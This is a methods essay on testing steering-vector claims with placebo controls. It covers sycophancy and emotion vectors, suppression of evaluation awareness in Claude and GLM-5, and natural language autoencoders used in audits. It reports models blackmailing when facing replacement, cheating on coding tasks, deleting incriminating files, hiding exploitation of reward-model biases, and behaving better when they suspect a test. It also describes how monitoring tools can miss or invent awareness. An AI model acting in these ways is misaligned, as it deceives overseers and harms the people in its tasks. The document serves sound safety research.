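| Null family | How each draw is made | Draws above the real effect | Adjusted p | Draws with cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | A random direction in the whole space | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0% |
| Main subspace | A random combination of the eight main directions of variation in the activations | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 7.8% |
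| Sign-randomized | Reverse each **d**ᵢ with probability 1/2, then average | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 25.3% |

At the preset threshold of 0.01, the vector beat the first two families but not the third. The unadjusted p-values, by the usual Monte Carlo formula, are 1/321, 1/321 and 5/321. Holm's correction for multiple tests multiplies the smallest by three and leaves the largest unchanged. The vector would have passed with two exceedances in the third family instead of four. In an earlier run with 100 draws per family, no vector could have passed, because the smallest possible adjusted p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03.

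Luo and colleagues also required the real vector to beat the null families on the items where each vector worked worst, measured by the seventh-lowest of its 128 effects. For the real vector this was −1.5, which means that it made some answers more sycophantic. It failed this part of the test against all three families, so the audit's overall verdict was negative. But they hadn't measured the power of this part, so they treat the result as a failure to establish specificity, not as evidence that the vector lacks it.

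### What the sign flips leave in place

Randomly reversing the differences was supposed to destroy the concept and keep everything else about how the vector was built. However, a quarter of the sign-randomized vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original. The four that outperformed the original had similarities between 0.80 and 0.93, so these placebos were close copies of it.

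Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 128 differences were identical. Any average of them with random signs would be a multiple of the same vector, and after rescaling to the right dose it would be either **v** or −**v**. About half of the null draws would tie with the real vector, giving a p-value of about 0.5, even though the pairs agreed perfectly. The evidence of that agreement is that the real average is much longer than the averages with random signs, and rescaling removes this difference.

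Real differences agree only partly. Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosine similarity is approximately

A = (typical size of a difference's component along **v**) / (typical length of a difference)

where "typical" means the root mean square. A was 0.61 for this vector, and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more of them wouldn't help. In 21 combinations of model, layer and dataset, all from two related series of Qwen models, the simulated standard deviation was never below 0.44.

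Because of this overlap, the test had trouble distinguishing the real vector from near-copies of itself, so the failure is weak evidence against the vector. It is still a failure, though. The overlap also doesn't invalidate the p-value of 0.0156, which depends on exchangeability. Here that means that without the concept, either member of a pair was equally likely to come out on the positive side. Luo and colleagues recommend that anyone using sign flips report A and the distribution of similarities alongside the p-value.

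Even if the vector had passed the sign-flipping test, its effect could have come from the first word of the replies rather than from sycophancy. In the texts used to build the vector, the positive reply always began with "No" and the negative one with "Yes", so flipping a pair's sign reverses both differences together.

Among the 960 null vectors, isotropic directions had an average effect of 1.12, about 26% of the real vector's, so a disturbance of this size reduced measured sycophancy somewhat even without the concept. Null vectors with a similarity of about 0.3 to the real one had 73% of its effect, and those with about 0.7 had 91%. Many different directions would therefore have worked nearly as well, so it would be a mistake to call this one *the* sycophancy direction. However, steering with −**v** changed the score by −3.90, a reversal that general disruption would be unlikely to produce.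 This check requires only one extra run.

### A test that some vectors pass

Luo and colleagues also ran positive controls, because a test that nothing passes would be uninformative. They built vectors meant to make a model continue an English text in French and required them to pass every part of the test, using 512 test items and 999 draws per family. These vectors passed in both Qwen3-14B and a DeepSeek model. A vector for reducing toxic language passed in the DeepSeek model but not in Qwen3-14B.

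All three passes are sensitive to small systematic differences between the two sides of the pairs. Luo and colleagues used Rosenbaum's Γ to measure how much the passes depend on exchangeability. At Γ = 1.10, the chance that a given member of a pair comes out on the positive side can be as high as 52.4% instead of 50%, which in the worst case would make all three passes nonsignificant.

Another of their experiments is a good placebo test for anti-sycophancy. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with a user who is wrong and one with a user who is right. A vector that makes a model more truthful shouldn't make it contradict the user who is right. They tried the vectors in two models with two scoring methods. In all four combinations, steering raised the score for correcting users who were wrong, which is the figure a paper would normally report. In three of the four, it also lowered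 the score for the right answer when the user was right. In those three, the vector probably works at least partly by making the model disagree with people.

The results differed again when people rated the models' written replies. In DeepSeek, the vector made the reply factually correct 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, without reducing accuracy when the user was right. In Qwen, the gain was under 2 points and not significant.

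### Beating the null with the wrong label

Most CAA vectors may do better than SteerCheck's main example. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested four models and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and survival instinct. Across 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength, the vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while all three types of null vector averaged close to zero. Raj drew 20 null vectors of each type per setting and counted how often the real one beat their 97.5th percentile:

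| Null | Settings in which the real vector won |
|---|---|
| Random direction, equal length | 105 of 109 |
| Random direction, equal KL | 92 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels within pairs | 79 of 109 |

The counts are more informative than the averages because shuffled vectors point towards the behaviour as often as away from it, so their average effect would be about zero even if half of them worked very well. The shuffled vectors were the hardest to beat, as in SteerCheck. Raj treats the counts as descriptive because there are so few draws.

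A vector can beat random directions and still have the wrong label. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from multiple-choice questions about whether an action is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. Each answer had a fixed letter, such as C for "expected". They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors, and measured whether steering favoured the old letter or the intended meaning. With the original letters, the vectors raised the target answer's score relative to the alternative by 4.63 more than random directions of equal length did. With the five other assignments, the effect in favour of the old letter was between 3.00 and 4.13, while the effect in favour of the meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18, so the vectors mostly steered the models towards a letter.

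This doesn't happen with every dataset. On another set of moral judgements, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter. But the check is easy, and a random direction can't replace it, because random directions don't favour the letter C either.

### One vector, several tasks

A steering vector's label can also depend on the vector's strength. Hewitt trained a single vector to steer a model towards four tasks, one at each of four strengths. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but adding them together steered it towards a third, unrelated task.

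These results contradict the common assumptions that lengthening a steering vector gives more of the same concept and that adding two vectors gives both concepts at once. If neither assumption is reliable, a label such as "sycophancy" applies only at the strengths where someone has tested the vector.

Hewitt found the vectors by searching for this behaviour with gradient descent. It is unclear how often an ordinary CAA vector would behave this way, and SteerCheck's vector at least had the opposite effect when its direction was reversed. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are no more natural than trained vectors, and that trained vectors steer better. Either way, the experiments show that a network can process a single direction in very different ways. Researchers should test a vector at several strengths and look for unintended effects. They should do the same for the null vectors,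 because a placebo that has no effect at one strength may have one at another.

### Emotion vectors and misaligned behaviour

One of the most prominent steering claims about safety is that representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 influence how often it blackmails, cheats on programming tasks and flatters users. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic report this in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They don't claim that the model feels anything.

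To build the vectors, they had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories per emotion. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions, which removes whatever the stories have in common. They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text. These steps reduce confounding before any steering.

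In a further check, the prompts differed only in the dose of a painkiller that a user claims to have taken. As the dose rises from safe to dangerous, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active. The vectors therefore aren't just responding to emotional words.

In the first steering test, the model chose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. The researchers converted its choices to Elo ratings, as used in chess, and steered the model while it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by an average of 303. If two activities had been equally popular, the model would choose the steered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% of the time with "hostile".

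The test covered vectors for 35 emotions. The more strongly a vector's activation had been associated with preferred activities, the more steering with it raised preference (r = 0.85). A general disturbance wouldn't produce this pattern, so the 35 vectors serve as reasonable controls for one another. But they could all be working through a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant, so the correlation isn't evidence for 35 separate mechanisms.

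In the blackmail test, an early, unreleased version of the model played an email assistant that is about to be replaced and learns of an executive's affair. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the model used blackmail 22% of the time without steering. Steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering towards "calm" lowered it to 0%. On programming tasks that the model couldn't solve legitimately, cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as steering towards "desperate" increased, and steering towards "calm" again reduced it.

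These vectors were built in the same way but had large effects in opposite directions, which makes general disruption a poor explanation. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, so more negative emotion doesn't simply mean worse behaviour. For these tests, Anthropic's summary compares emotion vectors only with one another and gives no rates for random directions or vectors matched by KL divergence.

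Emotion vectors might instead work by changing word choice. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) steered three open models along two axes, from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited. Steering towards excitement reduced refusals and increased sycophancy, while random directions had little or no effect. They suggest that words such as "sorry" and "can't" lie in the calm, unpleasant region, so steering away from it makes the model less likely to begin a refusal. Steering might affect blackmail in a similar way. But Anthropic reports that steering towards "desperate" sometimes increased cheating while the model's written reasoning stayed composed, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation.

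Most replications in other models have examined how the vectors are arranged. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found that the main axis of variation among emotion vectors tracks pleasantness in two open models, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.83, compared with 0.81 in Claude. This is weak evidence about behaviour, and Sofroniew and colleagues themselves expect a simple model of word meanings to show a similar structure. *Gemotions*, an informal replication of the blackmail test in a Gemma model, found blackmail rates of 89% with added desperation, 82% with added calm and 86% without steering. These changes are in the same directions as in the original test, but with, say, 100 runs per condition, differences of 3 or 4 points from the baseline would be well within chance.

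The evidence therefore supports the claim that something in the "desperate" vector makes this version of Claude more likely to blackmail and cheat, but it is less clear that "desperation" is the right name for it. The stories about desperate characters probably also involve urgency, high stakes and a lack of options, and subtracting the average over all emotions would leave these in the vector.

Fake emotions would be a good test of whether the effect on blackmail is specific to "desperate", much as tests of evaluation awareness use vectors built from unrelated sentences. Researchers could generate stories about characters who are left-handed, in a hurry or short of money, extract vectors by the same procedure, match their KL divergence on neutral prompts to that of "desperate", and measure blackmail at several strengths. If "in a hurry" raised blackmail as much as "desperate" did, the effect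 would be real but the label too specific. With 99 fake concepts, the rank of "desperate" among them would also give a p-value. If the researchers had picked "desperate" out of the 171 emotions because it looked interesting, the comparison would have to account for that choice.

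## Judging steering evidence about evaluation awareness

Developers also use steering in safety tests, because a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test than it would in deployment. The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three remedies: make tests resemble deployment, limit what models learn about tests in training, and suppress the awareness itself. Anthropic's researchers have tried the third. They find a direction that seems to represent being tested, steer the model away from it, and rerun the alignment test. They treat the result as better evidence of how the model would behave in deployment.

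The formula δ̂ = δ + b + ε applies here too. When steering changes the rate of misbehaviour, δ is the effect of no longer suspecting a test, and b is the effect of everything else the vector does to the model. A control vector should have the same b and no δ. If misbehaviour doesn't increase, we also need to know whether steering removed the awareness, since δ could be zero because the model still suspected a test.

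### Fourteen vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported steering the model away from 14 vectors. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The controls were ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the first ten.

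The main test consisted of 100 honeypots, artificial scenarios that give the model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself.

| Model and steering | Said it was being tested | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, no steering | Over 80% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, away from evaluation vectors | Significantly less with every vector | 0% to 5% for most vectors, 8–9% at most |
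| Sonnet 4.5, away from random SAE features | Smaller reductions | 0% |
| Sonnet 4, no steering | Less than Sonnet 4.5 | About 11% |

The 8–9% figure is weak evidence on its own. Comparing 8 misaligned actions in 100 with none in 100 gives a p-value of about 0.007, but this test treats the prompts as the units, and the claim is about the vectors. If the labels were unrelated to the vectors' effects, the 24 vectors would be exchangeable, and the one with the largest effect would be among the 14 evaluation vectors 58% of the time.

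The number of vectors with any effect is more informative. If exactly five of the 24 vectors caused misaligned actions, the chance that all five would be evaluation vectors is 4.7%, and if exactly four did, the chance is 9.4%. Readers can get the number needed for this calculation by counting the points above zero in the card's plot.

Even then, exchangeability is doubtful. The researchers hand-tuned the steering strength to get the largest observable effects without garbled output, and the four prompt-pair vectors differed in length from the random features. A random SAE feature may also be unrelated to honeypots, which would make it a weak placebo for much the same reason as a random direction.

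The effect of steering varied between tests. On 50 prompts that tempted the model to sabotage research, misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. On a test about financial crimes, misaligned actions stayed at zero. In longer audits, the strongest vectors had a larger effect than any random feature, but mostly by making the model go along with harmful instructions rather than pursue goals of its own. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, and some vectors raised its misbehaviour above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concluded that later training had improved the model's behaviour partly through evaluation awareness and partly in other ways.

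The card also includes a check without steering, which b can't affect. The researchers took ten responses to each honeypot from the earlier version and tested whether four of the evaluation features predicted misbehaviour. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features separated good behaviour from bad slightly better than chance. This is useful support, but the prompts could confound the result, since a clumsily written scenario might look both more artificial and more obviously wrong. When the researchers used only activations from the prompt, all ten responses to a honeypot had identical activations, so a randomization test should reassign whole prompts.

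Anthropic itself raises two further explanations. A vector might combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, although none of the prompt pairs mentions good or bad conduct. Steering might also have degraded the model's reasoning. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, whereas the unsteered model usually discusses such decisions when it misbehaves. Even if evaluation awareness affects the model's behaviour, the model need not be scheming, because recognising a test could simply remind it of its principles.

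### Unrelated sentences in Claude Opus 4.6

The result was different for the next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. According to Hua, who works on the same problem, steering it away from evaluation awareness made it mention tests less but had little effect on misbehaviour. Anthropic had stopped training on prompts that resembled its honeypots. Hua's tentative explanation is that the model's good behaviour depended less on the thought that it was being tested.

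For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used four evaluation vectors and a better type of control. It built the control vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to evaluation, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These vectors are built the same way as the evaluation vectors, so they are more likely to have the same side effects.

One of the four evaluation vectors had a substantially larger effect than the other three and the controls. It came from a pair of sentences contrasting an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with one having a real conversation. Steering away from testing with this vector moderately increased misbehaviour in automated audits, mostly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. The card says only that there were "several" controls. Even if there were 16, one of the four evaluation vectors would have the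 largest effect 20% of the time if the meaning of the sentences made no difference.

Anthropic also points out that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, steering would remove a safeguard that would also protect the model in deployment.

On tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes, misbehaviour stayed near zero under every vector. This offers little reassurance, because the steered model probably still suspected a test. Anthropic sampled activations from 50 word fragments in each blackmail transcript and used an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words, to look for unspoken awareness. Steering nearly eliminated spoken awareness, but unspoken awareness remained fairly high despite falling substantially.

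The absolute level of unspoken awareness is hard to interpret because one suggestive description out of 50 was enough to count a transcript as aware. If the oracle gave false alarms independently on 2% of fragments, it would flag 64% (1 − 0.98^50) of transcripts from a model with no awareness. Running the oracle on ordinary conversations would show how much of the remaining awareness is real.

METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It still recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply. Anthropic used the suppression method again in its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview.

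### The bookshelf vector

Outside researchers can steer models with public weights, but not Claude. The Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) repeated the Opus 4.6 procedure on one such model, GLM-5, using the blackmail scenario. The details here come from Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news article about the team's post, so any detail a reader needs to rely on is worth checking in the post itself.

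One of the team's control vectors came from two sentences about a woman placing a book on the top or bottom shelf. It changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector built from evaluation and deployment prompts. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" often made the model say it was being tested, and it didn't blackmail anyone. The effects of some vectors reversed as the team increased their strength. The team also monitored scores on mathematics and tool-use tests to check that steering hadn't badly damaged the model's abilities.

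If steering with a vector about bookshelves can produce blackmail, then blackmail under an evaluation vector is much weaker evidence that evaluation awareness had been preventing it. Smith's article suggests that developers should rely less on unrelated vectors as baselines because they aren't neutral, but that would discard this comparison, which is the most useful part of the experiment.

One reading of the result is that the claim fails its placebo test, because vectors made from sentence pairs have large side effects and the evaluation vector's effect is not unusual. The other is that the placebo isn't inert, because the bookshelf vector changes GLM-5's evaluation awareness. The "top shelf" result fits this second reading, since talk of testing rose as blackmail fell. In that case, evaluation awareness may well affect blackmail, and δₚ isn't zero for this control.

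A control could also affect evaluation awareness if the model detects the steering itself. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models to detect vectors added to their activations, and the best model detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts that were not in its training. If a model treats such interference as a sign of a test, any vector could increase its evaluation awareness. It is unclear how far this applies to models without the fine-tuning.

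Measuring the overlap between the bookshelf and evaluation vectors wouldn't settle the matter, because the part they share could be the side effect. Three other experiments would be more informative:

| Experiment | If the blackmail is a side effect | If it comes from reduced awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Build 99 more vectors from unrelated sentences | Many change blackmail without changing awareness | Those that leave awareness alone leave blackmail alone |
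| Steer in scenarios where the model doesn't suspect a test | Misbehaviour rises there too | Little or no change |
| Steer a model trained to misbehave only when it suspects a test | Misbehaviour may rise or stay the same | Misbehaviour falls |

The 99 vectors would also provide a p-value for the evaluation vector, which a few controls can't do. But using them requires a good measure of awareness, and the model's statements about being tested are a poor one.

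For the second experiment, suitable scenarios may already exist. Souly and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, produced simulated tasks that none of the models they tested could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. In causal terms, these tasks are a placebo population for the steering vector. They are also an alternative to steering, because a model that can't recognise a test gives the tester no awareness to suppress. (Souly and colleagues still list evaluation awareness and the range of scenarios among their limitations.)

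Despite the bookshelf result, the UK AISI team thinks Anthropic's experiments are probably revealing real evaluation gaming. But it also thinks that more work is needed to be confident in the results, and that safety claims based on steering should be made cautiously. The team also tried vectors that changed GLM-5's representation of the test's purpose, such as safety or capability. In preliminary results, these worked at least as well as vectors that suppressed the idea of a test.

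That judgement seems fair for Sonnet 4.5, where the random features caused no misaligned actions and the unsteered responses supported the same conclusion. The bookshelf result came from a different model, so it doesn't directly refute Anthropic's findings, but it does make the size of b an open question for every model tested with only a few controls.

### Steering when the right answer is known

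For Claude and GLM-5, nobody knows how the unsteered model would behave if it did not suspect a test. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (ICLR 2026), Hua and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model whose behaviour differed between evaluation and deployment in a known way. They first trained it on documents stating that it used type hints, which are notes in Python code about the kind of data a variable holds, during evaluation but not in deployment. The documents also said that the model recognised a particular cue as a sign of evaluation. Further training then made the model behave as the documents described.

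Steering against evaluation awareness made the model write code as it did in deployment, even when the cue was present. The researchers built the vector from the original model, before the extra training, so they didn't need to know how the trained model represented the planted behaviour. In a separate post, Hua reports that steering such models in the opposite direction produced test behaviour on deployment prompts. General disruption is unlikely to make a model add type hints, though it might make a model omit them.

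This is a good positive control because it shows that when awareness of a test drives a behaviour, steering can reveal what the model does without that awareness. However, the experiment provides little evidence about false positives, because awareness was the cause here. A useful negative control would be a model that recognises the same cue but uses type hints equally often in both settings. If steering reduced its type hints too, the vector would be doing something other than removing awareness. Type hints are also a harmless habit that the researchers had trained to follow a clear signal, and a tendency to blackmail may depend on suspicion much less consistently.

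Steering is harder to evaluate when awareness is unspoken, because the transcript provides no independent way to check whether the steering worked. A planted difference is therefore especially valuable. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open models on misalignment scenarios and found that most almost never mentioned being tested. It then used probes and steering on a model organism to study awareness that a model acts on without expressing.

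The survey part of that work also suggests an easier check. Awareness depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario was, and it disappeared when the researchers removed instructions that encouraged models to reflect on their own thinking. A tester could therefore reduce awareness by editing the prompt and, separately, by steering. If misbehaviour rose by a similar amount in both cases, side effects would be a less likely explanation, since an edited prompt and a steering vector should have different side effects.

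### Reading a placebo table

In a small experiment from September 2026, researchers steered Qwen3.6-27B with a vector built from 270 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt said that a script would check the answer and the other said that a person would evaluate it. Steering towards the script made the model more willing to let someone die in one simulated scenario and to leak confidential documents in another. The researchers suggested that the model adopts a different persona depending on how it expects its work to be graded.

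A reader of their post pointed out that the prompts also differed in what the grader rewarded, since the script checked correctness and the person judged overall quality. The reader separated the two differences and added a Gaussian control, a random vector of the same length. Each cell below gives the result of steering away from automated grading, then towards it, at a strength of 0.3. A larger reward-hacking gap means the model did more to satisfy the grading rule at the expense of a good answer.

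| Vector | Death | Leaking | Reward-hacking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% → 84% | 34% → 92% | 5 → 32 |
| Who grades only | 32% → 74% | 82% → 90% | 8 → 30 |
| What the grader rewards only | 22% → 92% | 38% → 92% | 11 → 16 |
| Gaussian control | 54% → 36% | 94% → 48% | 17 → 14 |

The control in the bottom row is a random vector, which has no meaningful "towards" or "away", so only the size of the change matters. On leaking, the control produced a difference of 46 points and the original vector 58, so the original vector's effect hardly stands out. The contrast is much clearer for the deaths (18 points against 70) and the reward-hacking gap (3 against 27). But with a single random vector, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2.

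At a strength of 0.1, the control gave death rates of 66% and 72%. At 0.3, the rate was lower in both directions, which suggests that strong steering of any kind may reduce this behaviour. General disturbance could therefore account for some of the fall to 14% under the original vector, but it less easily explains the rise to 84%.

The middle rows show that "automated grading" is too simple a label. Leaking varied with what the grader rewards, while the reward-hacking gap varied mostly with who does the grading. The table lacks two important rows, one for the unsteered model and one for vectors from unrelated sentence pairs. Other readers asked for the unrelated-pair vectors, giving top and bottom shelves as one example, and the researchers agreed that the experiment should have included them.

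### A placebo for the 43%

The 43% figure for Claude Mythos 5.2 is the share of audit transcripts that scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, not a measure of the effect of steering. According to cheema, the share was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge assigns the score. A score from 2 to 5 means that the evidence of awareness is weak or that the awareness is unconnected to anything the model does. The figure also matters for the public version, Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

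The most useful placebo would be a set of transcripts in which the model has no reason to suspect a test. Anthropic could use real conversations, or simulated tasks like those of Souly and colleagues, matched to the audits for topic, length and opportunities to misbehave. It would mix them with the audit transcripts without telling the investigator or the judge which were which. A model may still suspect a test during real use, so the share of placebo transcripts scoring 6 or more would be an upper limit on the pipeline's false-alarm rate for such transcripts.

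A positive control would supply the other number needed, which is how often the pipeline detects awareness that really did shape a choice. Models like the one with the type hints would be suitable. If f is the false-alarm rate and s the detection rate, the true share π satisfies

0.43 = sπ + f(1 − π), so π = (0.43 − f)/(s − f)

The answer depends heavily on both rates, as these invented values show:

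| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 45% |
| 30% | 90% | 22% |
| 5% | 60% | 69% |

The error could therefore go either way, but Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation only that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Comparisons between models need the same controls for each, because a rise from 32% to 43% could reflect a change in the false-alarm rate.

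A separate placebo would test the claim that awareness shaped a choice. The investigator could look for an irrelevant state that the readouts also show, such as noticing that a prompt is in formal English. The judge could then use the same scale to score that state's influence on the choice. If irrelevant states often scored 6 or more, the pipeline would be finding connections too easily.

Even if the 43% figure were accurate, it wouldn't show how Mythos 5.2 behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, which is why cheema objects that there is no estimate of the effect on behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of an audit's transcripts and awareness shapes a choice in 43%. If the model behaved well in all of that 43% only because it suspected a test, its misbehaviour rate without awareness would be 45%. If the 2% came entirely from cases where the model thought nothing was real, the rate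 without awareness could be zero. To narrow that range, Anthropic could write two versions of each scenario that differ only in how artificial they look, confirm that the awareness score is lower in the more realistic version, and publish the misbehaviour rate for both.

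## Judging explanations in words and reports of introspection

Some of the newest safety evidence comes from tools that translate a model's activations into text, or from asking the model to report on its own internal state. Both methods produce fluent text regardless of what is happening inside the model, so the plausibility of an explanation is not evidence that it is correct. A tool built to describe activations will also describe random noise, and a model asked about its thoughts will usually give some answer.

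### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does the same job as an SAE, but with English text in place of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in May 2026. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives one activation **h**, taken from one layer at one word fragment. It writes a description z of up to about 500 word fragments.
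2. The reconstructor reads only z and estimates the activation, giving **ĥ**.
3. Training adjusts both copies to minimize the average of ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been trained on input that has an activation in place of a word. The team therefore first trained both copies on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Claude only the text that had produced each activation and told it to describe what a language model reading that text must be "thinking about". The verbalizer therefore first learned to write about thoughts by imitating guesses made from the text.

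The NLAs explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after this preparation and 60% to 80% after full training. As with SAEs, good reconstruction doesn't show that the description is right. Quoting the prompt would also help the reconstructor, and NLAs do sometimes quote it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training scores each description against one activation and doesn't require it to rule out rival descriptions. If "the model suspects a test" and "the scenario looks artificial" lead to equally good reconstructions, training doesn't favor the true one.

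### What Anthropic checked

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French or shuffling their order made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also checked claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. Many were false, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring words. Deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but not consistently enough to verify an individual claim. These checks do not measure the accuracy of claims about the model's thinking, which are the ones that matter for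 safety.

Editing a description is a more direct test. In one experiment, a system prompt rewarded Claude Opus 4.6 for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually answered with an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so steering did more than make a mentioned word more likely. But a random vector is a weak placebo, and the original behaviour was so fragile that the experiment apparently couldn't be replicated through Anthropic's public interface.

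### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

NLAs were most useful in the audit as a source of hypotheses. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the reply was in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. Across five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. Mentions of those other languages are a good placebo outcome, because an NLA that named foreign languages at random would have named them too. The descriptions led the team to search for faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. This discovery is strong support for the descriptions because it doesn't depend on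 the NLA being right.

In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate analysis of SAE features supported this.

The audit also used NLAs to look for unspoken evaluation awareness. As with the activation oracle, one suggestive description out of 50 was enough to count a transcript as aware. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. The team used 50 real coding sessions as a placebo population, and 2 (4%) were flagged. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. With 50 sessions, the true placebo rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate slightly above 5% on an evaluation isn't clearly higher than the placebo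 rate.

The measure also fell, or stayed the same, when the team rewrote prompts to look more realistic. But both comparisons change the text as well as the model's beliefs, so someone reading only the transcripts might have noticed the same difference. Steering towards evaluation awareness raised the measure, which is a useful positive control for the verbalizer. The verbalizer should mention testing when researchers add a "testing" direction to the activations it reads, but it would do so whether or not the model believed it was being tested.

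### An audit tool that already knows the answer

Anthropic then gave an automated auditor the harder task of finding the hidden motivation of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had been trained on invented documents about a study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. To succeed, the auditor had to notice odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and also establish that the model knew about the biases.

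| What the auditor could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| No training data | Some successes, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved | No reliable improvement |
| All the training data | More successes | No reliable improvement |
| Only the data from the first stage, which contained the invented documents | No benefit, since search alone did well | No reliable improvement |

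The 12% to 15% success rate without training data is therefore a real gain over the baselines. However, the team built the NLA from the misaligned model itself, so the verbalizer's weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. The verbalizer may have been recalling the study rather than reading it from the activation. The information is useful to an auditor either way, but only a reading from the activation would show that the model was thinking about reward-model biases when it wrote the recipe.

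A good placebo would give the same verbalizer activations from the ordinary Haiku 3.5. If its output still mentioned reward-model biases, the mentions would be coming from the verbalizer's own weights. A better design would give the altered model's activations to a verbalizer built from the ordinary model, because that verbalizer's weights don't contain the secret. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, did something close to this with models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and gave the difference to an NLA trained for the original. The NLA recovered the word for most of the altered models. Subtraction also removes much of what the two models have in common, including the prompt.

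### Placebos for a single explanation

Suppose an NLA reports that a model thinks "this feels like a constructed scenario". Four placebos can help determine where the sentence came from:

| Replace | With | If the claim still appears |
|---|---|---|
| The activation | One from another prompt | It doesn't depend on this activation |
| The activation | Random noise of the same size | It is part of the verbalizer's default text |
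| The verbalizer | A reader given only the transcript | The transcript is enough to suggest it |
| The verbalizer | An untrained one | NLA training isn't what produced it |

For the first placebo, a researcher could take activations from 99 similar email tasks in which nothing suggests a test. The verbalizer's output varies between attempts, so the test statistic could be the share of 20 descriptions that contain the claim. If 6 of the 99 placebo activations score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is 7/100, or 0.07. Activations from random web pages would make the test too easy to pass, because descriptions of a web page about gardening, for example, would rarely mention a scenario at all.

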